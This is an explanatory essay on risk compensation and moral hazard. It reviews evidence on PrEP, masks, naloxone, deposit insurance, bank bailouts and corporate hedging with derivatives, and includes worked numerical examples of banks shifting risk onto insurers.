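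Other infections rose more clearly as PrEP spread. *Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 studies in which people knew they were taking PrEP. Most showed some increase in sex without condoms. The odds of a sexually transmitted infection were 24% higher with PrEP, a difference just short of statistical significance, and 47% higher in studies that finished in 2016 or later. A larger review of 23 studies, *The impact of HIV preexposure prophylaxis on bacterial sexually transmitted infection occurrence* (2024), found 15% more infections after men started PrEP. Chlamydia rose by 31%, while syphilis did not change.

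Men may also start PrEP because they are already taking more risks. *Questioning risk compensation* (von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,326 PrEP users in the Copenhagen region. Their sexually transmitted infections rose from 35.3 to 81.2 per 100 person-years, but the number of tests roughly tripled. Adjusted for testing and age, the rise was 35%. The rise began 10 to 20 weeks before the men started PrEP, which von Schreeb and colleagues see as evidence against risk compensation.

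The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because a recent infection was one way to qualify for PrEP in Denmark. Infections would therefore cluster just before the start date even if nobody's behaviour had changed. When the researchers excluded the six months before PrEP, the adjusted rise was 91%. PrEP could also have prolonged a period of riskier behaviour that it did not cause.

*Community-level changes in condom use and uptake of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis* (2018) reports that consistent condom use among gay and bisexual men in Melbourne and Sydney fell as quickly as PrEP use rose. Men who were not taking PrEP also used condoms less, according to UNSW's *Lancet HIV paper garners international attention* (2018). They may have relied on their partners' PrEP, but it could not protect them from a partner who was not taking it. HIV infections still fell, according to i-Base's *Broad PrEP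 access in Australia reduces HIV infections*.

The offset for HIV is probably small. If PrEP prevents 90% of infections and users take 35% more risk, the offset is 0.04. PrEP doesn't prevent chlamydia, so the engineering effect is zero and every extra infection is a loss, although antibiotics can usually cure the disease.

Couples in Kenya and Uganda responded differently. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation Following PrEP Initiation* followed couples there in which one partner had HIV. The share having sex without a condom fell from 65% to 32% in the month after the other partner started PrEP, and stayed near that level for two years. The couples knew that one partner had HIV, which may explain the fall, but the study had no comparison group and so cannot show the cause.

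Sex workers have a stronger motive to compensate, because they can charge more for sex without a condom. *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers* (Toh, Lépine and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 500 women in Senegal to immediate or delayed referral for PrEP. Those referred immediately were 11 percentage points more likely to report using a condom with all of their last three clients. However, the analysis included only 308 of the 500 women, and some may have exaggerated their condom use.

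### Masks and vaccines during covid-19

Early in the pandemic, the WHO warned that masks might give people a false sense of security (*No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior*). Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau argued in the BMJ in 2020 that such fears were a poor reason to withhold protection. Few studies of covid existed, so they relied largely on earlier research into other measures, including bicycle helmets, HPV vaccination and PrEP.

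Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation.

| Behaviour studied | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from others, laboratory experiments | 10 of 13 found less distance when the other person wore a mask |
| Distance from others, field experiments | 5 of 6 found the same or greater distance when people wore masks |
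| Leaving home under mask rules | 5 of 10 natural experiments found an increase, 4 no change and 1 a decrease |
| Touching one's face | Most studies found less touching among mask wearers |

Most of the laboratory experiments asked people how close they would stand to a figure on a screen, which could not infect them. In one, people kept their normal distance from masked figures and moved further away from unmasked ones. The masks had not drawn anyone nearer than usual, but a simple comparison of the two distances would show people standing closer to masked figures. Aranguren and colleagues found that people interacted at closer distances when someone wore a mask, but concluded that the compensation was partial at best.

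There is somewhat stronger evidence that people compensated by going out more. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data and found that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home after mask orders began. They also went more often to restaurants, where people take their masks off to eat. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether this increased or reduced transmission overall. Going to a shop more often may be reasonable if other people's masks make it safer.

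*Health Behaviours among Travellers Regarding Risk Compensation Following COVID-19 Vaccination* explains that some people expected covid vaccines to have a similar effect. This is difficult to test because some governments relaxed their rules for vaccinated people, so someone who stopped wearing a mask after vaccination may have been following official advice.

Covid tests raise the same concern, although they don't protect people from catching the virus. Millest and colleagues describe a survey at two American universities in which students who got tested more also attended more risky events, especially if they believed testing made them safer. But students who attended more risky events also had more reason to get tested. In a randomised trial of antibody tests, receiving a result did not significantly change people's precautions.

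### Naloxone

Naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose if someone gives it in time. Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee studied American state laws that made it easier to obtain, and reported that the laws led to more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts. They also reported that deaths did not fall overall and rose in the Midwest. They called this moral hazard, but risk compensation is a better description, because naloxone lowers the user's own chance of dying.

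Their findings have other possible explanations. Illicit fentanyl, which is much stronger than heroin, was spreading through the United States at the same time and reached some regions before others. Deaths could therefore rise after a naloxone law even if users took no more risks. The date of a law is also a poor guide to when people got naloxone. Emergency visits might even rise because people who would have died at home without naloxone may survive to reach hospital. *How do naloxone-based interventions work to reduce overdose deaths* adds that the moral hazard research does not explain in what circumstances wider access would increase deaths.

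Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion about the laws. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* cites analyses that link them to 9 to 14% fewer overdose deaths. A later study, *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time*, examined orders that let pharmacists supply naloxone without an individual prescription. It supports wider access and describes its findings as consistent with earlier evidence against moral hazard.

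Users also have a strong reason to avoid needing naloxone, because it can cause sudden, severe withdrawal. In the pilot interviews for *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, one person called it the worst pain they had ever experienced. Everyone interviewed denied taking more risks because naloxone was available, but such denials are weak evidence, and some thought that other users might. *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* makes the more limited argument that the lives saved outweigh any compensation, which means the offset is below 1.

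### Why most of the responses were small

Of these measures, PrEP in open use shows the clearest signs of compensation. Many gay men used condoms mainly because they feared HIV, and PrEP removed much of that fear. The other measures were less closely linked to people's reasons for being careful, which is Hedlund's condition about motive. A 12-year-old given the HPV vaccine is unlikely to have been avoiding sex for fear of cervical cancer, and a circumcised man still has reason to use condoms to prevent pregnancy and other infections.

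Many people received advice along with the protection. Circumcision programmes, for example, offered condoms, HIV tests and education about safer sex, so studies of them measured the combined effect of circumcision and these services. *Learning That Circumcision Is Protective against HIV* suggests that compensation could be larger among men who have traditional circumcisions, because they generally don't receive such counselling.

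People may also forget that they are protected. A girl vaccinated at 11 may not think about the vaccine when she first has sex years later, whereas most PrEP users take a pill every day. This is a plausible reason for the difference, but the HPV and PrEP studies did not test it.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying an effective measure for fear of compensation can do more harm than the compensation would. In the PROUD trial, about one extra man caught HIV for every 13 who waited a year for PrEP. The researchers delayed PrEP to test it and offered it to everyone once the benefit was clear. A clinic that withheld it from similar men for fear of compensation would do them the same harm.

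Fear of risk compensation has probably left some people without protection. *A Decade of HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis (PrEP)* reports evidence that American health workers may be reluctant to prescribe PrEP because they think it encourages risky behaviour. Similar fears have limited the supply of naloxone and may have delayed the use of masks. The number of resulting infections or deaths is hard to estimate because cost, shortages and doubts about effectiveness also caused delays.

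Anyone deciding whether to wait can compare the increase in risk-taking they fear with the increase that would cancel the benefit. If PrEP cuts the risk of HIV by 86%, users would have to take about seven times as much risk to lose that protection, which is far more than any change in PROUD or the Danish study. A much smaller increase could cancel the benefit of a less effective measure.

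## Deposit insurance and bank bailouts

When a bank takes more risk because a government insures its deposits, its response is moral hazard, since it can leave much of the loss to the insurer. People who take more sexual risk on PrEP, by contrast, may catch chlamydia themselves. The evidence on banks is unusually detailed because laws and court cases have added or removed their protection on known dates, and banks publish their accounts.

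### Why insured depositors stop watching

A bank lends money for years but promises depositors they can withdraw their money at any time, so it cannot repay everyone at once. If depositors fear that the bank will fail, each of them does best to withdraw before the others, and the rush can make a sound bank fail. Deposit insurance removes the reason to rush by guaranteeing that depositors will be repaid even if the bank fails.

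The United States introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933 as a temporary policy. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2017) puts the first coverage limit at $2,500, or about $46,000 in 2016 dollars. By 2016, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guaranteed about $7 trillion of deposits with a $75 billion fund, backed by federal taxpayers.

People with uninsured savings have a reason to check what a bank does with them, and to withdraw them or ask for more interest if the bank looks reckless. Deposit insurance removes that reason. The bank's shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but do not have to cover any further shortfall. Their stake is the bank's capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts.

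Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and insured deposits of 95. It can choose a safe project that returns 100, or a risky one that returns 120 or 70 with equal probability. If the risky project succeeds, the shareholders keep 25. If it fails, they get nothing and the insurer pays the missing 25. The table compares this bank with one that has deposits of 75.

| | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
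| Average return | 100 | 95 |
| Deposits of 95: shareholders expect | 5 | 12.5 |
| Deposits of 95: insurer expects to pay | 0 | 12.5 |
| Deposits of 75: shareholders expect | 25 | 22.5 |
| Deposits of 75: insurer expects to pay | 0 | 2.5 |

With deposits of 95, the shareholders more than double their expected payoff by choosing a project that is worth 5 less in total. They gain 7.5 and the insurer loses 12.5. With deposits of 75, they prefer the safe project because they have far more of their own money at stake. Their preference changes at deposits of 80, where either project gives them 20.

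Uninsured depositors who knew the first bank's plans would also keep it from choosing the risky project. They would put in 95 only if the bank promised to repay 120, because they would be equally likely to get 120 or 70, an average of 95. The shareholders would then get nothing even if the project succeeded.

### The guarantee as a put option

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, however little it is worth by then. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, treated a deposit guarantee in the same way. If a bank's assets A fall below its insured deposits D, the shareholders can in effect hand the assets to the insurer, who takes over the debt to depositors. The shareholders' final payoff is

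max(A − D, 0) = (A − D) + max(D − A, 0)

The last term is what the insurer pays. It is zero when the bank does well and grows with the bank's losses, so a wider spread of outcomes makes the guarantee more valuable even if the average outcome is no better.

Merton could therefore price the guarantee with the standard formula for options, which the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published in 1973. With D measured in today's money,

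value of the guarantee = D × N(y) − A × N(y − s)

where s = σ√T and y = ln(D/A)/s + s/2. Here σ is the yearly volatility of the bank's assets, T is the length of the guarantee in years, and N(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below y. The table gives the value of a one-year guarantee for a bank with assets of 100.

| Volatility of assets | Deposits of 95 | Deposits of 75 |
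|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.39 | Under 0.01 |
| 10% | 1.89 | Under 0.01 |
| 20% | 5.52 | 0.58 |

A bank with little capital gains 3.6 at the insurer's expense by doubling its volatility from 10% to 20%, while the bank with more capital gains less than 0.6 from the same change. However, insurers rarely know a bank's volatility. As the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* explains, the formula needs both the value and the volatility of the underlying assets, and a bank's loans have no daily market price.

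The option account leaves out the profits a bank will earn in later years if it survives, which economists call its charter or franchise value. Suppose these profits are worth 20 to the shareholders of the bank with deposits of 95. The safe project then gives them 5 + 20 = 25 and the risky one gives them 12.5 + 10 = 22.5, so they choose the safe one. A guarantee raises a bank's future profits by letting it borrow at lower interest rates, so in principle it can make shareholders either more or less cautious.

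### State insurance and the wartime farm boom

Eight American states passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917. Each law created a fund that member banks paid into, with no state guarantee behind it. The Supreme Court ruled that national banks, which held federal charters, could not join, so insured and uninsured banks competed in the same places.

In a longer paper, also called *Stealing Deposits*, Calomiris and Jaremski (2016) used records of about 9,000 state banks and 1,900 national banks from 1900 to 1920. They compared insured banks with national banks in the same state, to control for local booms, and with uninsured state banks nearby, to control for anything that favoured state banks in general.

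Insurance raised a member bank's deposits by about 31% and its loans by about 25%, relative to these comparisons. Members also kept smaller buffers, with cash falling by 3.5 percentage points as a share of assets and capital by 2.6. The timing supports the view that insurance caused these changes. Nebraska and South Dakota both passed insurance laws in 1909, but the laws had no effect until the states passed further legislation, and deposits at their state banks rose sharply only once the insurance was working.

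Depositors also behaved differently when banks were insured. Uninsured banks attracted fewer deposits if they had lent out more of their assets, held more foreclosed property or had less capital. These warning signs made almost no difference to deposits at insured banks.

Much of the banks' response to insurance depended on their opportunities to lend. Crop prices almost doubled between 1914 and 1919 because of the First World War, and farmers borrowed to plant more. Insured banks expanded most in counties whose crops had risen most in price, and these price differences account for between one-third and two-thirds of the measured effects of insurance. A researcher who looked only at years without such a boom could easily conclude that insurance did little harm.

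Prices collapsed after 1920. All the state insurance systems stopped paying during the decade, and depositors lost money in every state system except Texas's. Calomiris and Jaremski cite studies showing that insured banks failed more often than uninsured ones in Kansas and Texas. The difference partly reflects which banks joined, since Kansas banks could choose whether to join and the safer ones tended to stay out. By 1920, uninsured Kansas banks had capital of 17% of assets, compared with 13% for insured banks.

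Felipe Aldunate, by contrast, found that banks insured under these schemes gained deposits but took no more risk and failed no more often. Calomiris and Jaremski reply that he used only three pairs of states, and only one year before and one year after insurance began. But the old reports they relied on contain neither interest rates nor direct measures of loan quality, so they had to infer risk mostly from the size of banks' buffers.

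### Savings and loans with nothing left to lose

American savings and loan associations took deposits and made home loans, often at rates fixed for 30 years. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages and lost their capital. Regulators let many insolvent associations stay open. Congress also raised the limit on insured deposits from $40,000 to $100,000 in 1980 and loosened the rules on what associations could invest in.

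Suppose a bank's assets have fallen to 90 while it owes 95. If it plays safe, its shareholders get nothing and the deposit insurer pays 5. If it takes a gamble with an even chance of leaving its assets at 110 or 50, the shareholders can expect 7.5 on average and the insurer can expect to pay 22.5. The gamble reduces the bank's assets by 10 on average, but the shareholders have no reason to refuse it.

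*Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) lists several studies that document more risk-taking in the savings and loan crisis. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. This figure overstates the cost of moral hazard, since rising interest rates had caused large losses before any associations took extra risks. It does include the cost of regulators' delay, since closing an association in 1981 would have prevented its later losses.

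### Comparing countries

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tends to make banking crises more likely. The effect was stronger where coverage was more generous, where institutions were weak and where the government had stopped controlling bank interest rates.

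But a government may introduce deposit insurance because it expects trouble in its banks, and the insurance will then appear to cause a crisis that was already coming. Mississippi and Washington, for example, seem to have passed their state laws in hasty reaction to bank failures, which is one reason Calomiris and Jaremski left them out.

Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu (2014), in *How does deposit insurance affect bank risk?*, studied 4,109 listed banks in 96 countries before and during the global financial crisis. Banks were riskier in countries with more generous deposit insurance from 2004 to 2006. During the crisis, from 2007 to 2009, banks were safer in countries that had deposit insurance, as one would expect if it prevented runs.

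Demirgüç-Kunt wrote in the World Bank's *Deposit Insurance and the Global Financial Crisis* that deposit insurance did more harm in calm years than good in the crisis, which would be an offset above 1. However, the comparison gives a unit of bank risk the same weight in 2005 as in 2008, when a wave of failures could have done far more damage to the economy.

Explicit deposit insurance may also replace a broader, unspoken promise of rescue. *How do insured deposits affect bank risk?* by Lambert, Noth and Schüwer cites a study of 15 European countries in the 1990s in which explicit insurance reduced banks' risk-taking. The proposed reason is that a government that has promised to protect small depositors can more credibly refuse to rescue everyone else, so the bank's other lenders start to monitor it.

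### Removing a guarantee in Germany

German law long guaranteed the debts of two kinds of public bank, local savings banks and the larger regional Landesbanken. Private banks complained that this broke European rules on state aid. In July 2001 Germany agreed to end the guarantees, but the public banks could keep issuing guaranteed debt until July 2005.

Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, matched savings banks to their business borrowers from 1996 to 2006. After the decision, the average borrower's financial health score was 7.5% better, the average loan was 17.2% smaller, and borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more interest. The savings banks that had lent to the riskiest firms changed most. These changes occurred despite a recession in Germany in 2002 and 2003, which should have weakened borrowers.

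A recession might also make any bank more careful, so Gropp and colleagues compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee. On a logarithmic scale of distance from insolvency, the savings banks improved from 3.18 to 3.68, while the others fell from 4.26 to 3.62. The difference between these changes is 1.14, but more than half of it comes from the decline of the other banks. If the recession hit those banks harder, the comparison exaggerates the guarantee's effect.

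By contrast, Fischer and colleagues found that after July 2001 the Landesbanken lent to riskier firms than other banks did, and at lower interest rates. The change was greatest at those that expected their credit ratings to fall most. The Landesbanken also sold large amounts of guaranteed bonds while they still could. By 2006, seven of them sponsored 8.4% of the world market in short-term debt backed by mortgages and other assets.

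Fischer and colleagues blame the four-year transition. The banks knew at once that their future profits would shrink, so they had less to lose by taking risks, but their lenders were still guaranteed and had no reason to restrain them. This explanation fits the franchise value account and suggests that a government withdrawing protection should do so quickly.

The result for the savings banks is also disputed. Körner and Schnabel, in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, conclude that these banks took more risk, not less, once the guarantees ended. They attribute the savings banks' higher funding costs to the Landesbanken passing on their own increased costs, rather than to closer scrutiny by lenders. Savings banks get most of their money from depositors who have other insurance, so it is unclear who would have started monitoring them in 2001.

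Guarantees may also affect unprotected banks. *The impact of state guarantees on banks' risk-taking* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2006) found that protected banks did not take more risk but their competitors did. A guaranteed bank can borrow cheaply and undercut its rivals, whose thinner profits leave them less to lose if they fail. A study that used those rivals as its unaffected comparison group would understate the guarantee's total effect.

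### Expecting a rescue

A bank can also count on a rescue that no law has promised. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, estimated how likely each German bank was to be rescued, using regional political conditions that affect rescues but should not affect a bank's risk directly. Raising that likelihood by two standard deviations increased the probability of serious distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. Warnings from supervisors did not reduce the effect, but measures aimed directly at the bank's managers did.

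During the 2008 crisis, the United States government invested $205 billion in banks through its Capital Purchase Program. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) compared banks that the government approved for the program with similar banks that it turned down. The approved banks did not lend noticeably more, but their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with the rejected banks. They also bought more risky securities and fewer safe ones.

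The ratio of capital to assets at the approved banks rose by 13.6% relative to the others, so they had become safer by the measure regulators watched most closely. But their estimated default risk rose by 21.4%. If moral hazard caused the whole rise, the offset was above 1, since the extra capital alone should have made the banks less likely to fail.

Some banks won approval but never received the money, and they increased their risk by a similar amount. This suggests that the signal that the government would protect them mattered more than the cash or any conditions attached to it. But the government did not choose banks at random, and it may have approved those that were heading for worse trouble anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to rule this out by using banks' connections to politicians on the House finance committees, which could influence approval for reasons unrelated to a bank's prospects.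 Their results held, but politically connected banks may differ from others in ways the data do not record.

Lenders reacted as the theory predicts. In *TARP and market discipline*, Forssbæck and Nielsen (2016) examined the interest that 123 American bank holding companies paid on subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts. Riskier banks paid more, but the difference was smaller where a rescue was more likely. Esade's *Risky business* describes research covering 1980 to 2014 that found bailouts encouraged the rescued institutions to take more risk.

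### Capital, premiums and supervision

Lambert and colleagues studied a smaller change in protection, the October 2008 increase in the US insured limit from $100,000 to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. The increase raised total insured deposits from roughly $4.8 trillion to $5.3 trillion. Some banks had many more accounts above the old limit than others. The researchers matched 671 banks whose insured deposits rose sharply with 671 similar banks whose insured deposits did not.

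Over the next two years, the model predicted about 3 more failures a year per 1,000 affected banks, on top of 11 per 1,000 in the other group. These are predictions from banks' accounts, not counts of actual failures. Affected banks also moved more of their assets into commercial property loans. More of those loans went bad, but the difference became clear only in the third and fourth years.

Among the affected banks, only those with relatively little capital became riskier, as in the worked example. Lambert and colleagues note that capital was not randomly assigned to these banks, so cautious management might explain both the high capital and the restraint. Even so, the evidence is consistent with the theory that a large stake of shareholders' money weakens the response.

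A capital rule that requires the same capital for every loan in a category gives a bank no reason to avoid the riskiest loans in that category. Duchin and Sosyura's results show this weakness, because the rescued banks increased their risk mostly within categories.

Risk-based premiums reduce the subsidy directly by charging riskier banks more for their insurance. In the worked example, an insurer that charged 12.5 for guaranteeing the risky project would leave the shareholders with nothing on average, and any charge above 7.5 would make them prefer the safe one. If premiums matched its risk, a bank would pay the full price of its protection, as firms do when they hedge with derivatives. But it is hard to measure a bank's risk in time. Duchin and Sosyura cite a model by George Kanatas in which a bank whose premium depends on periodic checks looks safe when it is checked and gambles in between.

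According to the World Bank, deposit insurance did less harm in calm years and more good in the crisis in countries where supervisors had the power to step in early, for instance by replacing a bank's managers. The American state schemes of the 1920s combined weak supervision with premiums that took little account of risk, so their collapse is a poor guide to how a well-run scheme would perform.

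### The failures of 2023

On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in California, and regulators closed it the next day. The bank had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insured limit, so its customers had good reason to monitor the bank. Most still kept their money there until the last days, then tried to withdraw it at the same time.

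Regulators decided to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York, which they closed that weekend. The FDIC recovered the cost of covering the uninsured deposits through a special charge on other banks. Shareholders lost their investment, so the decision gave them little reason to take risks, but large depositors now had reason to expect that the insurance limit would not apply to them next time.

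In May 2023 the FDIC set out three options: keep a limit on cover for all accounts, insure every deposit, or raise the limit substantially for accounts businesses use to pay wages and bills. It favoured the last option because a firm cannot easily spread its payroll over dozens of banks. In 2025 Senators Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks proposed insuring up to $10 million in accounts that pay no interest, at all but the largest banks. Supporters argued that businesses would otherwise move their money to giant banks that they expect the government to rescue. Small banks were also the main supporters of state deposit insurance schemes a century earlier, when large banks objected to covering losses on other banks' farm loans.

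The extra risk from a higher limit depends partly on how closely large depositors monitor their banks now. If most monitor them as little as Silicon Valley Bank's customers did, insuring them would prevent some runs and remove little useful scrutiny. If their scrutiny does restrain banks, the experience of the state schemes suggests that the harm from removing it could stay hidden until the next boom. In either case, Lambert and colleagues' results support requiring thinly capitalised banks to raise more capital before the limit goes up.

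## Hedging with financial derivatives

An insured bank can take risks partly at the insurer's expense. A company that hedges pays someone else to take on a risk, so it gets no free protection to exploit. But it may respond by borrowing and investing more, which could leave it safer or riskier than before.

### Insuring against a warm winter

A gas utility sells less gas in a warm winter. It can protect itself with a weather derivative, a contract whose payout depends on the weather. According to projectfinance.law's *Weather Derivatives as a Financing Tool*, about 85% of these deals depend on temperature, typically through a count of heating degree days. A day that averages 50°F adds 15 to the count, because it is 15 degrees below 65°F.

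Suppose a utility earns $20 million in an ordinary winter of 4,000 degree days. One winter in four is warm, with 3,400 degree days, and the utility earns $14 million. For $1.2 million a year, it buys a contract that pays $10,000 for every degree day below 3,800, which comes to $4 million in a warm winter.

| Earnings, $ million | Ordinary winter | Warm winter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the contract | 20 | 14 | 18.5 |
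| With the contract | 18.8 | 16.8 | 18.3 |

The contract costs the utility $0.2 million a year on average, and the utility still bears the loss on the first 200 missing degree days. The utility also cannot increase the payout by running its business badly, because the payout depends only on the temperature. A deposit insurer, by contrast, pays more when a bank's own risky bets lose money.

The utility accepts this cost because a bad year could force it to miss debt payments or cancel projects. Suppose it owes lenders $13 million a year, which it can pay after any winter. With the contract, it could borrow more to build a pipeline, owe $16 million a year, and still pay after any winter, even before the pipeline earns anything. It would then have expanded without becoming more likely to default. But if it borrowed until it owed $17.5 million a year, it would fall short after every warm winter.

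In both cases, the utility borrows and invests more after hedging, but its total risk rises only in the second. So evidence that hedged firms expand does not show that they have offset the protection from hedging. Researchers also need to measure the risk that remains, for example through swings in a firm's income or share price.

### Firms that start using derivatives

Wayne Guay's 1999 study followed 234 American non-financial firms that began using derivatives in the early 1990s. *The Effects of Derivatives on Firm Risk and Value* (Bartram, Brown and Conrad, 2008) reports that the firms' total risk fell in the following year, as did their exposure to interest rates. Their sensitivity to the stock market did not change significantly. If the firms had taken enough extra risk elsewhere to cancel the protection, total risk would not have fallen.

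But the derivatives may not have caused the whole fall. Beatty (1999), in *Assessing the use of derivatives as part of a risk-management strategy*, warned that comparisons can mislead when derivatives are only one part of a firm's strategy. A firm that starts hedging might also sell a volatile business, for instance. Guay and Kothari (2003), in *How Much do Firms Hedge with Derivatives?*, found that the typical firm's derivatives were modest relative to its size and cash flows. Such small positions make a large effect on total risk less plausible, and they gave many firms little new protection to respond to.

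Bartram and colleagues compared derivative users with similar non-users among 6,888 non-financial firms from 47 countries. The users' cash flows were 10 to 25% less volatile, and their share returns 3 to 10% less. An unmeasured difference between the groups could explain these results only if it were large, equivalent to about two standard deviations of debt levels.

Hentschel and Kothari, whose study Bartram and colleagues cite, found no significant link between derivatives use and share price volatility among 425 large American firms. Hedged firms may have taken more risk elsewhere, or unusually risky firms may have hedged until they were about as risky as other firms. Comparing users with non-users cannot distinguish between these explanations.

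### When a new hedge becomes available

In *Risk Management and Firm Value* (2013), Francisco Pérez-González and Hayong Yun found that weather derivatives led energy firms to invest more and carry more debt, and raised the firms' market value. Researchers cannot order large companies to start or stop hedging, as Pérez-González told Stanford GSB, so he and Yun studied what happened after weather derivatives arrived in 1997. Utilities whose income had varied most with the weather before then had the most to gain from the new contracts, whatever their investment prospects.

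The extra debt could fit either version of the pipeline example. The higher market value suggests investors approved, but shareholders can also gain from risks that fall mainly on lenders, as the insured banks' shareholders did.

*Corporate Hedging and the Variance of Stock Returns* (2019) reports that when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced derivatives for new commodities, the variance of share returns fell by up to 40% at firms that depended on those commodities. A 40% fall in variance makes the typical swing about 23% smaller. Firms that hedged more also invested more and had better access to credit. They relaxed another precaution by holding less cash, yet their shares still became less volatile. This is good evidence that firms can expand while their total risk falls, although share prices in ordinary years are weak evidence about rare disasters.

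Companies may also change their managers' incentives once they can hedge. *Corporate Hedging and the Design of Incentive Compensation Contracts* reports that chief executives of the most weather-exposed firms received less pay and fewer equity incentives after weather derivatives became available. Any later change in those firms' risk-taking could therefore result from the new pay contracts as well as from the hedging.

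Non-financial firms also use financial risk management mostly for near-term risks, according to Stulz (2024). A pipeline lasts for decades, so a firm that borrows to build one because it has hedged the next few winters may still have the debt after the hedge expires.

### Canadian oil producers lose their hedge

*Does Hedging Affect Firm Value?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2017) studies firms whose hedges suddenly became less effective. Canadian producers of light oil had hedged with contracts tied to the price of oil in Cushing, Oklahoma. In early 2012, pipeline shortages and maintenance at a major refinery made Canadian prices diverge from that benchmark. These contracts could have removed 54% of the variance in weekly Canadian prices in 2011, but only 26% after the disruption.

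In the 2014 version of their paper, Gilje and Taillard compared 46 Canadian producers with 38 similar American ones. Relative to the Americans, the Canadians cut investment by 29.6% of its average level. The cut was 53.9% among the more indebted half and not statistically significant among the rest. The 2017 version adds that affected firms reduced their debt, as one would expect if hedging had allowed them to borrow and invest more.

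The pipeline shortages also lowered the price of Canadian oil, which alone could have discouraged drilling. Gilje and Taillard reply that investment did not recover in periods when the price gap almost closed. This is not conclusive, because producers may have expected the gap to reopen. The stronger evidence is from the 2008 oil price crash, when hedges still worked and indebted producers did not cut investment significantly more than others.

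### Banks that pass on credit risk

A bank can hedge a loan with a credit default swap, paying a regular fee to a seller who compensates it if the borrower defaults. Regulators may then let the bank hold less capital against the loan, so it can lend more with the capital it already has.

*CDS and Credit* combined records of credit default swap trades with Germany's register of bank loans, from before and after the Small Bang, a reform of the European swap market. Banks that held more swaps on safer firms lent relatively more to those firms. Only banks that had been properly hedged before the reform went on to take more risk.

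The *Review of Finance* paper *Credit Default Swaps and Bank Regulatory Capital*, however, reports that banks buying more swaps on their borrowers had more bad loans, more junk-rated borrowers and a greater risk of extreme losses. The swaps significantly reduced risk-weighted assets, which determine required capital, only at banks with little capital. Thornton and di Tommaso likewise concluded that European banks used swaps to lower their capital requirements and take more risk. But a bank that already plans to lend to riskier firms has more reason to buy protection, so the swaps may not have caused all of the extra risk.

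Swaps can also weaken a rule meant to make banks safer. *Banks and capital requirements* (Aldasoro, Barth and colleagues, 2026) studied a capital buffer that European countries can raise or lower. It compared each bank's loans to similar firms in different countries in the same month. When a country raised its buffer by one percentage point, banks cut the uninsured share of their loans to firms there by about 53 percentage points. Banks can therefore meet a higher requirement without raising more capital. Total risk did not necessarily rise, because the swap sellers took on real losses in exchange for their fees.

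The most detailed recent evidence concerns synthetic risk transfers, in which a bank keeps a pool of loans but pays investors to cover some of the losses on it. Banks have used these transfers for more than $1 trillion of assets since 2016, according to *Recycling Risk* (Cortes, Fernandez Dionis and colleagues, 2025). The BIS paper *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* explains that a bank gets the same capital benefit as it would from selling the loans but keeps its relationship with the customers.

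*Synthetic, but how much risk transfer?* (Osberghaus and Schepens, 2026) gives an example of how transferring loan risk can increase a bank's risk. A bank has €10 of capital and two equally risky loans of €100. One loan has a regulatory risk weight of 40% and the other 60%, so the bank has €100 of risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of 10%. After transferring the risk of one loan, the bank makes new loans with a 40% weight until its ratio falls back to 10%. The example assumes that the new loans are as risky as the old ones and that the transfer removes all the risk of the transferred loan.

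| | Before | After transferring the 40% loan | After transferring the 60% loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loans | €200 | €300 | €350 |
| Loans whose risk the bank still bears | €200 | €200 | €250 |
| Official capital ratio | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The bank lends more in both cases, but it bears more risk only if it transfers the loan with the 60% weight, and this difference does not appear in the official ratio.

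Osberghaus and Schepens found that banks tend to transfer loans whose risk weights are high relative to their actual risk. They studied 351 transfers by 94 euro-area banks. European rules give lower weights to loans to firms with revenue below €50 million, so the weight jumps at that threshold even though firms just above and below it are similar. When a bank had lent a firm less than €15 million in total, it was 45% more likely to transfer the loan if the firm's revenue was €50–55 million than if it was €40–45 million. In similar tests at €40 million and €60 million, they found no such difference. The saving from this one rule was small, about 3% of capital for the median bank, though banks may exploit other mismatches.

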